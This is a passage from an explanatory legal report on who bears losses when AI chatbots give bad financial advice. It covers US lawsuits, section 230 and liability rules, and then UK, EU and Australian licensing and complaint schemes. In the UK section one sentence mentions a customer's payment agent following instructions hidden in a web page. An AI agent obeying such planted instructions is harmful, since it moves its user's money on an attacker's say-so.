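Warnings that vary with the model's confidence may help more. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool introduced answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. A tax chatbot could similarly flag uncertainty about whether a gift from abroad needs its own form, so the user would know which part of the answer to check.

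## Can the customer recover losses from the AI company?

Regulators sometimes recover money for customers, as the SEC did from Schwab, but they choose which cases to bring. If no regulator acts, a customer who loses money on a chatbot's advice has to bring their own claim.

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot and links it to her bank and brokerage accounts. She has told it that she will need her savings for a house in ten months, and she asks where to keep $80,000 until then. It recommends a fund that holds only semiconductor shares. She puts the full amount in the fund and later sells at a loss of $40,000. The company that built the model also runs the chatbot, and the company is not a registered investment adviser.

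No customer appears to have sued in the US to recover investment losses from the company behind a chatbot's advice. The closest case is probably one from July 2026, described in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). A California business owner says they relied on ChatGPT for confidentiality agreements that turned out to be defective. A customer who lost money on investments would therefore have to rely on older kinds of claim, each with a weak point.

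| Claim | What she has to prove | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed her a duty of care, broke it and so caused the loss | Duty, because she lost only money |
| Negligent misrepresentation | She reasonably relied on a careless false statement | The advice may be an opinion, and the company told her not to rely on it |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | The company accepted a position of trust and abused or neglected it | The company denies being her adviser |
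| Product liability | A defective product injured her or damaged her property | She has no injury or damage, and advice may not be a product |
| Consumer protection | The company deceived her about the service, which cost her money | The link between the deception and the $40,000 |

### Negligence and the economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, US courts generally do not award damages for carelessness that costs someone only money. The rule stops one mistake from leading to claims by everyone whose income it affects, and it holds people who have a contract to the terms they agreed to.

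The second purpose is the bigger problem for the woman because she has a contract with the chatbot company. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a homeowner said that his bank had carelessly handled his requests to change the terms of his loan. California's highest court rejected the claim because the two sides already had a contract, and it would not add a general duty of care.

The customer could answer that the economic loss rule has an exception for professionals. A client can sue a careless accountant or lawyer even when the only harm is financial. Courts have tied this exception to occupations with special training and standards. The company would say that it belongs to none of them, and she could reply that it sells the same service as people who do. Her argument is much stronger if the company advertised personal investment guidance than if a general chatbot happened to answer her question.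 The state also matters, since in 2013 Florida's highest court limited the rule to product liability cases.

If a court did find a duty, she would still have to show carelessness, and one bad answer is weak evidence of that. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. *Walters* was a defamation case, but any AI company would make the same argument about investment advice. The woman's best evidence would be the company's own test results. If the tests had shown that the model often ignored how soon a user needed the money, and the company launched the feature anyway, a jury could easily call that careless.

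### Negligent misrepresentation and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Negligent misrepresentation suits her facts better, because many states allow it for purely financial losses. But it normally requires a false statement of fact, and "This fund suits your goals" sounds like an opinion. Courts sometimes treat an opinion as a fact when the speaker claims knowledge that the listener lacks. She would have a much stronger claim if the chatbot had falsely told her that the fund had never lost more than 10% in a year.

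A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), shows how such a claim can succeed. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that he had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the airline owed him the C$650.88 difference, plus interest and fees.

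Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The decision binds no US court, but it is hard to dispute its main point, that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. The woman's case also differs from the Air Canada case because the airline knew its own fare policy, whereas nobody knows what semiconductor shares will do in ten months. Air Canada also failed to give the tribunal the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A US chatbot company would certainly produce its terms, including the warning not to treat answers as professional advice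 and the cap on damages.

### Fiduciary duty and the Advisers Act

State courts can find that a company owes a fiduciary duty even if it never registered as an adviser. They usually require that one party trusted the other and that the other accepted that trust. The woman can point to the linked accounts, the saved note about the house and any advertising that encouraged her to confide in the chatbot. The company can point to its terms and to its lack of discretion over her account, since she placed the order herself.

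Clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act, even though it imposes a fiduciary duty on advisers. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors, Inc. v. Lewis* (1979), a shareholder of a property investment trust sued the trust's adviser over excessive fees, poor investments and its failure to register. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Act gives clients only a limited right to cancel the contract.

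The majority reasoned that Congress had provided for damages suits in several other securities laws of the period but not in this one, although it had authorised the SEC to go to court. Justice White, in dissent, objected that every federal appeals court to consider the issue had allowed damages. He also thought it odd to recognise a client's right to sue and then withhold the usual remedy.

A client who cancels can get her fees back, minus the value of any service she received. The Court added in a footnote that she cannot recover a fall in the value of her investments this way. After a year's subscription, the woman could recover at most:

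12 × $20 = $240

She would recover none of the $40,000, but the section that lets her cancel may still help her. It makes an unlawful advisory contract void "as regards the rights of" the party that broke the law, and the Court assumed that clients could use it as a defence. If the company should have registered, she could argue that it cannot enforce its liability cap against her state-law claims. No court appears to have ruled on this argument in a case involving a chatbot. If the terms require arbitration, an arbitrator would normally decide the question.

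Some state securities laws go further. Under the Uniform Securities Act of 2002, a model law that many states have adopted, a client defrauded by a paid adviser can recover actual losses. If the adviser only lacked a required state registration, the client can recover the price of the advice, with interest and legal fees, but not investment losses.

### Product liability

Under product liability law, the woman would not have to prove that anyone was careless, at least in states that apply strict liability to design defects. But product liability covers injury and property damage, and courts do not count a fall in an investment's value as property damage. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, but they do not cover purely financial losses either.

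The law treats money lost because of an injury differently. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI harmed a man through ChatGPT's medical advice, and that he lost his career, ministry and home and faces years of physical and psychological recovery. If he proves that a defective product injured him, he can normally claim his lost earnings too. The woman can't claim her $40,000 on this basis because she wasn't injured.

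She would also have to show that a chatbot's advice is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to choose which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court said charts were different from the book because they are like a compass. A chatbot's explanation of semiconductor shares resembles the encyclopedia, but an agent that turns account data into orders is more like the chart.

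In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app but not over the ideas it expressed. The woman might call the failure to use her saved note a design defect. That argument could distinguish her case from *Winter*, but the economic loss rule would still apply.

### Consumer-protection statutes

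Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most let customers sue. The woman would have to identify something misleading about the service itself, such as a false claim that financial professionals check its recommendations. Vague praise such as "smarter guidance" usually doesn't count.

The remedy depends on the statute. California's Unfair Competition Law mainly gives customers back money the company took from them, so it would again yield about $240. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages but applies only to the deceptive practices it lists. Courts in several states have held that their consumer laws do not cover securities transactions. The woman could argue that her complaint is about a subscription, but the company would say that she lost the $40,000 on a security.

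State attorneys general have fewer of these problems because they can sue without having lost money themselves. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The reported allegations are about safety and health rather than investments. A state could bring a similar case over financial advice, but the state would decide how to settle and whether customers got anything.

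### Does section 230 protect AI output?

An AI company might try to defeat all these state-law claims with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue Facebook over a stranger's post.

The dispute is over who provides the words in a chatbot's answer. Supporters of protection under Section 230 argue that a model only rearranges what other people have written. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks Section 230 can cover generative AI, and relies on cases in which courts protected platforms whose algorithms treated all content alike. It also cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), though the Supreme Court decided that case on other grounds.

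On the other side, an article in the Daily Journal cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also make sentences out of words they have met before, and can still be liable for defamation. The author's firm represents a man suing Google over its chatbot. According to Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230 as a congressman, thinks it doesn't protect AI output.

The most relevant ruling so far is in a case against Meta brought by people who lost money on a worthless Chinese penny stock. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had lured them into chat groups that promoted it. They said scammers had used Meta's AI tool to write some of the advertisements' text and create images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under section 230, because language the tool had added was "still the creation of Meta". In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative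 AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) suggests one reading of the decision, that section 230 may cover a model's output when it repeats someone else's material word for word, but not when the model writes something new.

On the same day, the judge dismissed a similar case in which the victims complained only that Meta's algorithm had spread the advertisements. Another California judge took the same approach in September and ruled for Google on a claim over scam apps that other companies had put in its store (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

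On this reasoning, section 230 is a weak defence against the woman's claim, because no outsider wrote the recommendation that she put $80,000 into a semiconductor fund. The company would have a better argument if the chatbot had quoted a newspaper's false report about the fund. Senator Josh Hawley tried to pass a bill denying AI companies this protection, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it, according to Fortune (2025).

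In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it protection under section 230 (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). This makes an early ruling on section 230 matter even more in those states. Cope, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the decision will expose services to long and costly lawsuits. That cost also gives an AI company a reason to settle with a customer who sues it.

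### The obstacle for class actions

The victims of the penny-stock scheme still lost. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed their class action in June under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars most state-law class actions that allege false statements in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities. To get around section 230, the victims had argued that Meta itself helped create the false statements. The judge held that this argument made the 1998 act apply to their case.

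The act applies to suits on behalf of more than 50 people, so the woman can still bring her own claim. Someone who lost $500 on the same advice probably couldn't afford to sue. Thousands of such customers might try a federal securities fraud claim together, but they would have to show that the company knew its statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. That is very hard to show when a model makes a mistake no employee saw. A second judge has followed *Bouck* in two related cases, and the investors have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

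### New rules in California and New York

California now bars the defence that Air Canada tried. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI did so autonomously.

The law creates no new claim, so the woman would still need to show that the company owed her a duty. The company could still argue that the loss was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that she was partly to blame. The law may change little in practice, because judges were already unsympathetic to the defence. When Meta said in *Bouck* that software had reviewed the scam advertisements, Judge Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software.

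New York's Chatbot Liability Bill would help the customer even less. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An earlier version would have let users sue for their actual damages, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

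The amended bill covers chatbots that impersonate certain licensed professionals, including doctors, lawyers, engineers and psychologists. It does not list accountants or investment advisers, so the text does not support what its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, told Roberts about financial advice.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that lawmakers adjourned the same week. The two-year session ends at the end of 2026, so Gonzalez will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

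Governor Kathy Hochul could also resist a new version. On 20 November, she vetoed another bill by Gonzalez, which would have required AI companies to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. She supported the aim but thought the bill was too broad and possibly unconstitutional, according to Campbell's (2026) *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

### Proving the advice, the cause and the loss

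The woman needs a record of what she asked and what the chatbot answered. She can save the conversation, but the company holds much of the other evidence, such as the account data the chatbot received, its hidden instructions and the version in use that day. She can demand these records once her case is under way. Asking the chatbot the same question again proves little, because its answers vary.

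She might also ask the chatbot why it recommended the fund, but its answer should carry little weight at trial, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its recommendation. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, did something similar before suing Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault. He alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says that the chatbot told him so. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let the case proceed in July. The judge called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before seeing evidence.

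Causation depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she had already decided to buy semiconductor shares and the chatbot merely agreed, the company can say its answer changed nothing. It could also argue that she would have bought a broad stock fund instead. If such a fund fell by 10% over the same months, she would have lost $8,000 anyway, and the advice cost her only $32,000. She would reply that someone who needs the money in ten months would have left it in a savings account.

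Her own carelessness also counts. She put all the money into one industry, and the company had warned her to consult a professional. In most states, a jury in a negligence case would reduce her damages by her share of the fault. If it accepted the company's figure for the loss and found her 40% responsible, she would receive:

($40,000 − $8,000) × 60% = $19,200

In a few states, including Virginia and Maryland, any fault by the customer could defeat her negligence claim. If a liability cap like OpenAI's applied, she would receive $240 instead of $19,200.

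### Insurance

OpenAI or Google could easily pay $19,200. A start-up that runs its chatbot on another company's model may need its insurer to pay, and insurers have become wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The exclusions would hardly affect the woman, because general liability policies mostly cover injuries and property damage, and a few other harms such as defamation.

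Her claim would fall under errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over careless professional services. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has drafted what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for this kind of policy, which would exclude almost any claim involving the insured company's use of AI. If the woman won her case, the start-up would still owe her the money, but it might be unable to pay without insurance.

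Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. These could help customers indirectly, because an insurer that expects to pay for bad advice has a reason to test the chatbot first. But few laws require a company to buy such a policy. Only a handful of states require even human investment advisers to carry errors and omissions insurance.

### Dividing the loss between user, deployer and developer

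When a start-up deploys another company's model, someone also has to decide how much of the customer's loss each company should bear. Lawyers writing on LexBlog expect a long fight over that question unless Congress steps in. They compare it to the dispute over whether people who write cryptocurrency software are liable for what others do with it, which has gone on for years without a definitive answer.

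Most companies' terms already leave the loss largely with the user. Defenders of this arrangement can argue that she chose the tool, placed the order and would have kept any profit, and that cheap advice will disappear if every bad investment leads to a lawsuit. But the user is also the person least able to spot the mistake, because she sees only one answer while the company can test thousands.

Some legal scholars, such as Anat Lior, would instead treat AI much like an employee, whose employer pays for careless work even if the employer did nothing wrong. The deployer would then bear the loss. New York's bill also targets the company that operates a chatbot and exempts developers that only license their technology to it. But investments often fall even after good advice, so a court would still need a way to separate losses caused by bad advice from ordinary market losses. Otherwise the deployer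 would have to cover both, and a small deployer might respond by refusing to discuss investments with anyone.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025 to treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. A developer can fix a fault once for everybody, which no user or deployer can do. But the developer may know nothing about how a particular deployer uses the model. If the start-up's code failed to pass the woman's note about the house to the developer's model, the model never received the fact that made the fund unsuitable.

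A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when a licensed professional uses their tool, if the developers publish information about how the model works. The professional would stay responsible to the client. That could work well for an accountant who uses AI, but the woman had no professional to hold responsible.

According to Claims Journal, Delaware officials announced a plan in July 2026 to let firms run by AI become legal persons in their own right. A customer could then sue an AI adviser itself, but the people behind it could give it so little money that it couldn't pay the judgment.

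Making the deployer pay first seems the best option for customers, as long as they still have to show that the advice was careless. The woman knows which start-up took her $20 a month and, unlike her, the start-up can bargain with the developer over the cost of the model's faults. This works less well if the start-up is short of cash and its contract with the developer caps what it can claim back.

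## How do the UK, the EU and Australia draw the line?

In the US, the woman who lost $40,000 on a semiconductor fund would probably need a lawyer to seek compensation. In the UK, she could ask a free ombudsman to order it if the company behind the chatbot held a licence to advise her. Most of a customer's protection in the EU and Australia also depends on the firm's licence, but the three systems differ on which advice requires one.

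### Guidance, targeted support and advice in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates most UK firms that handle consumers' money. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it is a crime to carry on a "regulated activity" as a business without authorisation. Parliament and the Treasury decide which activities count, and the FCA can only recommend changes.

UK firms can give a saver with £30,000 in a bank account three kinds of help:

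- Guidance explains the options, for instance that shares have usually beaten cash over long periods but can fall sharply. It generally needs no authorisation.
- Targeted support, available since April 2026, suggests a product or action to a group of people with similar characteristics, such as savers who hold a lot of cash and have no expensive debts. Only authorised firms with the right permission can offer it, and it covers pensions and investments.
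- Regulated advice recommends a particular investment to this saver because of her own circumstances. The firm has to be authorised and must check that the investment suits her.

The FCA introduced targeted support because only about 9% of consumers get traditional advice. Chatbots fit this category badly because firms must define groups of consumers in advance, while a chatbot tailors its answer to one person. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance for the FCA, reports that authorised firms feel unable to offer the personal help people already get from unregulated AI platforms.

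The law is no more lenient towards those platforms, however. Since 2018, most authorised firms have given regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation. An unauthorised company can break the law by advising an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice is not personal. "Buy this fund" would count, but a general comparison of index funds and shares would not. In the US, SEC staff would treat that comparison as advice. The UK excludes newspapers and regularly updated information services whose main purpose is not to give advice, so a chatbot company could make much the same argument there as under *Lowe*.

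The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but tools built to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). This distinction is practical, but the statute covers what a company does, regardless of what else its product is used for. A court could therefore disagree with the FCA if a general-purpose chatbot tells someone to buy a named fund.

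A company that should have been authorised may also be unable to enforce its contracts. Under section 26 of the 2000 Act, a customer can recover what she paid an unauthorised firm, plus compensation for loss caused by parting with that money. A chatbot's customer might recover little more than her subscription. Section 27 could be worth far more to her, because it covers contracts that a customer makes with an authorised firm as a result of unlawful advice from someone else. In *Adams v Options* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a man undo his contract with an authorised pension provider because an unauthorised company had steered him to it.

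If an unlicensed chatbot unlawfully advised a user to buy a fund, she might therefore be able to demand her money back from the authorised platform that sold it. A court can let the platform keep the money if that is fair, taking into account whether the platform knew about the unlawful advice. No court is known to have applied either section to a chatbot, but the possibility of having to refund customers gives UK brokers a reason to care who supplies the agents that connect to them.

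### What comes with an authorised firm

Authorised firms must follow the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 and requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes avoiding foreseeable harm, offering fair value and communicating in a way customers can understand. Recommending a single-industry fund to someone who needs the money in ten months would be hard to defend under the Duty. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty, but they can sue for breaches of many other FCA rules, including the one on suitable advice.

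Under the Senior Managers Regime, firms must also name the people responsible for each important part of the business. If a bank's AI tool gives bad advice, the FCA can ask whether the manager in charge took reasonable steps to prevent it, and can fine or ban a manager who did not. US investment adviser law has no close equivalent.

The Financial Ombudsman Service is probably the most useful protection for someone who has lost money. The firm normally has eight weeks to answer a complaint. A customer who is unhappy with the reply can go to the ombudsman, who decides what is fair and reasonable and can award more than £400,000. She doesn't need a lawyer, and the decision binds the firm if she accepts it. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice, which SIPC in the US does not cover.

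A user of an unauthorised chatbot has none of this. She can still go to court, and British consumer law may help her more than US law would. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and a contract cannot remove that duty. Because the claim is for breach of contract, it can cover a purely financial loss. But she would have to show that the chatbot is a service, that the company was careless, and that any cap on damages was unfair. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, found in 2025 that the effectiveness of consumer law for AI can depend on the context.

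### The Mills Review

Sheldon Mills led the review for the FCA, which published it on 6 July 2026. He received 140 written submissions and commissioned an online survey of 5,026 people with a bank account between 21 and 29 April. The polling company set quotas for factors including age, internet ability and income-related measures such as housing, so that the sample would resemble UK consumers.

Among people who manage money in some way, 16% already used AI to help. The share was 20% for people reviewing investments and 17% for those managing debt, but only 7% for those dealing with bills. About one in five users of AI for finance had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements. Willingness to use AI fell as its independence increased:

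| Type of AI tool | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Assists the user | 36% |
| Acts with permission | 30% |
| Acts on its own within preset goals | 20% |

With a sample this large, chance would shift the main figures by only a percentage point or two. A bigger weakness is that respondents were judging descriptions of tools most of them had never used. People often say they would try a product and then don't, and some who reject an autonomous agent in a survey may accept one once their bank offers it.

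The survey also found that only 40% of respondents knew they would have no formal route to compensation if advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong. The other 60% includes people who said they didn't know, as well as those who were mistaken. In a separate FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, EconoTimes reported. Disclaimers are a weak remedy for this misunderstanding, because "not financial advice" does not tell people that the ombudsman will refuse their complaint.

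Mills argues that existing rules can cover AI without naming it because they apply to activities and outcomes whatever the technology, so he does not propose new rules specifically for AI. Firms that responded wanted help interpreting the rules more than changes to them, and none argued for a different system of senior manager accountability. A detailed rule could also have become outdated before it took effect, since more than 20 frontier models appeared during the review, which he started in late 2025.

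This reasoning is persuasive for banks and other authorised firms, but weaker for companies outside the regulatory perimeter, where the Consumer Duty and senior manager rules don't apply. Mills partly accepts this. He divides AI use into five levels, from a tool that a person operates to an agent that a person only monitors. He expects the Consumer Duty to come under serious pressure only at the last level, but he already sees pressure on the perimeter at the third, where AI recommends and the user decides. General-purpose chatbots have reached that third level.

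His first recommendation is therefore to review, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose AI for financial decisions and whether the perimeter still works. He also recommends a framework for agents that act for consumers, with standards for identifying an agent, recording the customer's permission and its limits, withdrawing that permission, and deciding who is liable. He favours developing these standards through Open Finance, the UK project to extend data sharing from bank accounts to products such as pensions and investments. He concedes, however, that people may adopt AI faster than the project progresses.

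Mills also recommends a free AI service for financial guidance, so that people can get good help without paying for a subscription. The remaining four recommendations are closer coordination between regulators, monitoring of more autonomous AI, a larger FCA testing lab, and AI tools for FCA supervisors.

By October the FCA had included six of the seven recommendations in its current work. In the longer term, Mills also wants it to ask the government for stronger powers, including some over activities outside its normal perimeter. But Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not push for legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). If the review finds that chatbots give what amounts to advice without being covered by regulation, new guidance may not be enough, and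 the FCA would have to reconsider that position.

### What the FCA expects of AI agents

The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026, a page setting out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The page creates no new law. Its main warning is that a company may need authorisation once its agent starts moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions.

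The FCA expects technology providers and social media platforms to look at what their agents do, because being a technology provider does not exempt a company from authorisation, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists the activities that may need authorisation: payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice. A product's need for authorisation can also change after launch. For example, an app that only displayed savings rates might need authorisation if an update let it open accounts.

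The UK's regulatory perimeter covers more of an agent's work than the US adviser definition does. Reading someone's bank accounts for a budgeting app is a regulated activity in the UK, even if the app doesn't deal with investments, whereas a US budgeting app needs no general licence. An AI company in the UK can use an authorised data connector to read the accounts.

An authorised UK firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplied the model. The FCA expects them to understand how much autonomy the system has, what could go wrong and how to control it in real time. Their position is much clearer than that of an American broker that admits outside agents. UK firms must also prepare for customers who send their own agents. According to Albu, the FCA wants firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and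 whether to accept its payments.

Some UK payment rules already go further than Regulation E. Since October 2024, banks have usually had to refund up to £85,000 to customers tricked by scammers into making a bank transfer. The rule predates consumer payment agents, so it is unclear whether it covers a customer whose agent follows instructions hidden in a web page. The customer and her bank could make much the same arguments as under Regulation E.

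The FCA also asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their financial answers, backed by operational safeguards. It advises consumers to decide whether to approve each transaction or set limits in advance, and to find out what protection they have, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The last suggestion is sensible, but the survey results imply that many people will misjudge their protection.

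The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers, and says it will use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without authorisation. So far it has mostly told companies to work out for themselves whether they need authorisation. A company with good lawyers can do that, but the FCA admits that it gets harder when a language model uses personal context, as almost every useful financial assistant does.

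### Personal recommendations in the EU

The EU's main law on investment services, a directive known as MiFID II, requires authorisation to give investment advice as a business. It defines advice as a personal recommendation about a transaction in a financial instrument, such as a share or fund. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on her circumstances, unless it is issued only to the public.

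Under this test, a chatbot that analyses a user's portfolio and recommends selling one fund and buying another looks very much like an adviser. Under the rules that supplement MiFID II, a recommendation made over the internet can be personal, and an investment firm is fully responsible for checking suitability even when an automated system gives the advice.

General-purpose AI companies have one promising exemption under MiFID II, which covers advice given in the course of another professional activity, as long as nobody pays specifically for the advice. OpenAI could argue that it charges the same $20 whether a customer asks about shares or recipes, though this would be less convincing for a product built around linked investment accounts. SEC staff, by contrast, treat a bundled fee as payment for advice.

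In the EU, national regulators grant the licences, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates their work. In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA told authorised firms that their management remains responsible for decisions made by people or AI tools, including when staff use outside tools such as ChatGPT. In March 2025 it warned investors that public AI tools are not authorised or supervised and have no duty to act in investors' best interest. Neither document settles when the company behind such a tool would need a licence.

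The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because its strictest financial provisions cover credit scoring and some insurance pricing, not investment advice. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the act had created uncertainty about the treatment of AI agents in finance. It also reported that British banks were ahead of European rivals in testing agents with customers, partly because of the FCA's approach.

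### Does the new Product Liability Directive cover lost money?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. Its preamble excludes "pure economic loss", so the directive does not cover customers who only lose money because of a faulty AI agent.

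If an agent buys the wrong shares, the customer therefore has no claim under the directive. A claim over bad advice faces a further obstacle, because the preamble states that information is not a product.

Some cryptocurrency losses may be an exception. If a faulty agent deleted the only copy of the key to a customer's wallet, it would have destroyed data, and the directive covers financial losses that result from that. The customer could try to claim the value of the coins. If the agent instead sent the coins to the wrong person, the key would be intact and the loss would be purely financial.

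Customers can still bring claims under national contract and negligence law, which differs between member states. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Australia licenses the firm behind the tool

Australia requires a licence for the widest range of advice. Financial product advice includes any recommendation or opinion intended to influence a decision about a financial product or class of products. Advice is personal if the provider considered the customer's goals, finances or needs, or if a reasonable person would expect it to have done so. All other advice is general, and a company usually needs a licence for that too. Only plain facts, such as a fund's annual fee, clearly fall outside this definition of advice.

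Saying that index funds are a better choice than individual shares could therefore require a licence in Australia, even though it would not be a personal recommendation in the EU. Australian law covers statements intended to influence someone's decision about a product, as well as statements that someone could reasonably regard as having that purpose. This weakens a chatbot company's defence that it did not intend to influence anyone.

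Australian law also specifies who the adviser is when no human gives the advice, a point disputed in the United States. Under section 961(6) of the Corporations Act, a person who offers personal advice through a computer program counts as the provider of that advice. "Person" includes a company, so the deployer would normally be responsible, even if another company built the model. The provider has a duty to act in the customer's best interests.

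Regulatory Guide 255, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission's (ASIC) 2016 guide to digital advice, explains how licensed firms should meet their duties. A firm needs at least one person who understands the technology and algorithms behind its advice tool. Someone qualified to give the advice must regularly review samples of it. ASIC also expects firms to keep records of their testing, control changes to the algorithm and be able to suspend the service if they find an error.

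ASIC wrote the guide for robo-advisers with fixed algorithms, and a firm that uses a language model would find it harder to show that anyone understands the technology. But sampling real advice works for both systems and would probably catch a chatbot that repeatedly failed to account for when customers needed their money.

A disclaimer doesn't turn personal advice into general advice. Staff at Westpac, an Australian bank, phoned customers to encourage them to move their pension savings into Westpac accounts. The callers said at the start that their advice was general and didn't take the customer's needs into account, but then asked about those needs. In *Westpac v ASIC* (2021), Australia's highest court held that the advice was personal. A chatbot that opens with the same warning and then asks about a user's mortgage would be in a similar position.

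Licensed firms that serve retail customers must join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free service whose decisions bind the firm if the customer accepts them. If a firm can't pay compensation for bad personal advice, a scheme of last resort can pay up to A$150,000. An unlicensed chatbot company is unlikely to be a member, so its users would have to sue or hope that ASIC takes action.

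### The four systems side by side

The complaint routes in the table are for customers of authorised firms. In all four places, the user of an unlicensed chatbot is mostly left with the courts, or with arbitration if the contract requires it.

| Place | Who must be authorised | Main duty | Where a customer can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Firms that advise on particular investments, arrange deals, read bank accounts for customers or make payments | Consumer Duty; personal advice must also be suitable | Financial Ombudsman Service, free; compensation scheme if the firm fails |
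| EU | Firms that make personal recommendations about financial instruments as a business | Act in the client's best interests; advice must be suitable | Out-of-court complaint bodies, which vary by country |
| Australia | Firms that give personal or general advice on financial products | Best-interests duty for personal advice; a warning must accompany general advice | Australian Financial Complaints Authority, free; scheme of last resort if the firm cannot pay |
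| US | Firms paid to advise others about securities as a business; brokers | Fiduciary duty for advisers; Regulation Best Interest when brokers make recommendations | FINRA arbitration for brokers; court or private arbitration for advisers; no free ombudsman |
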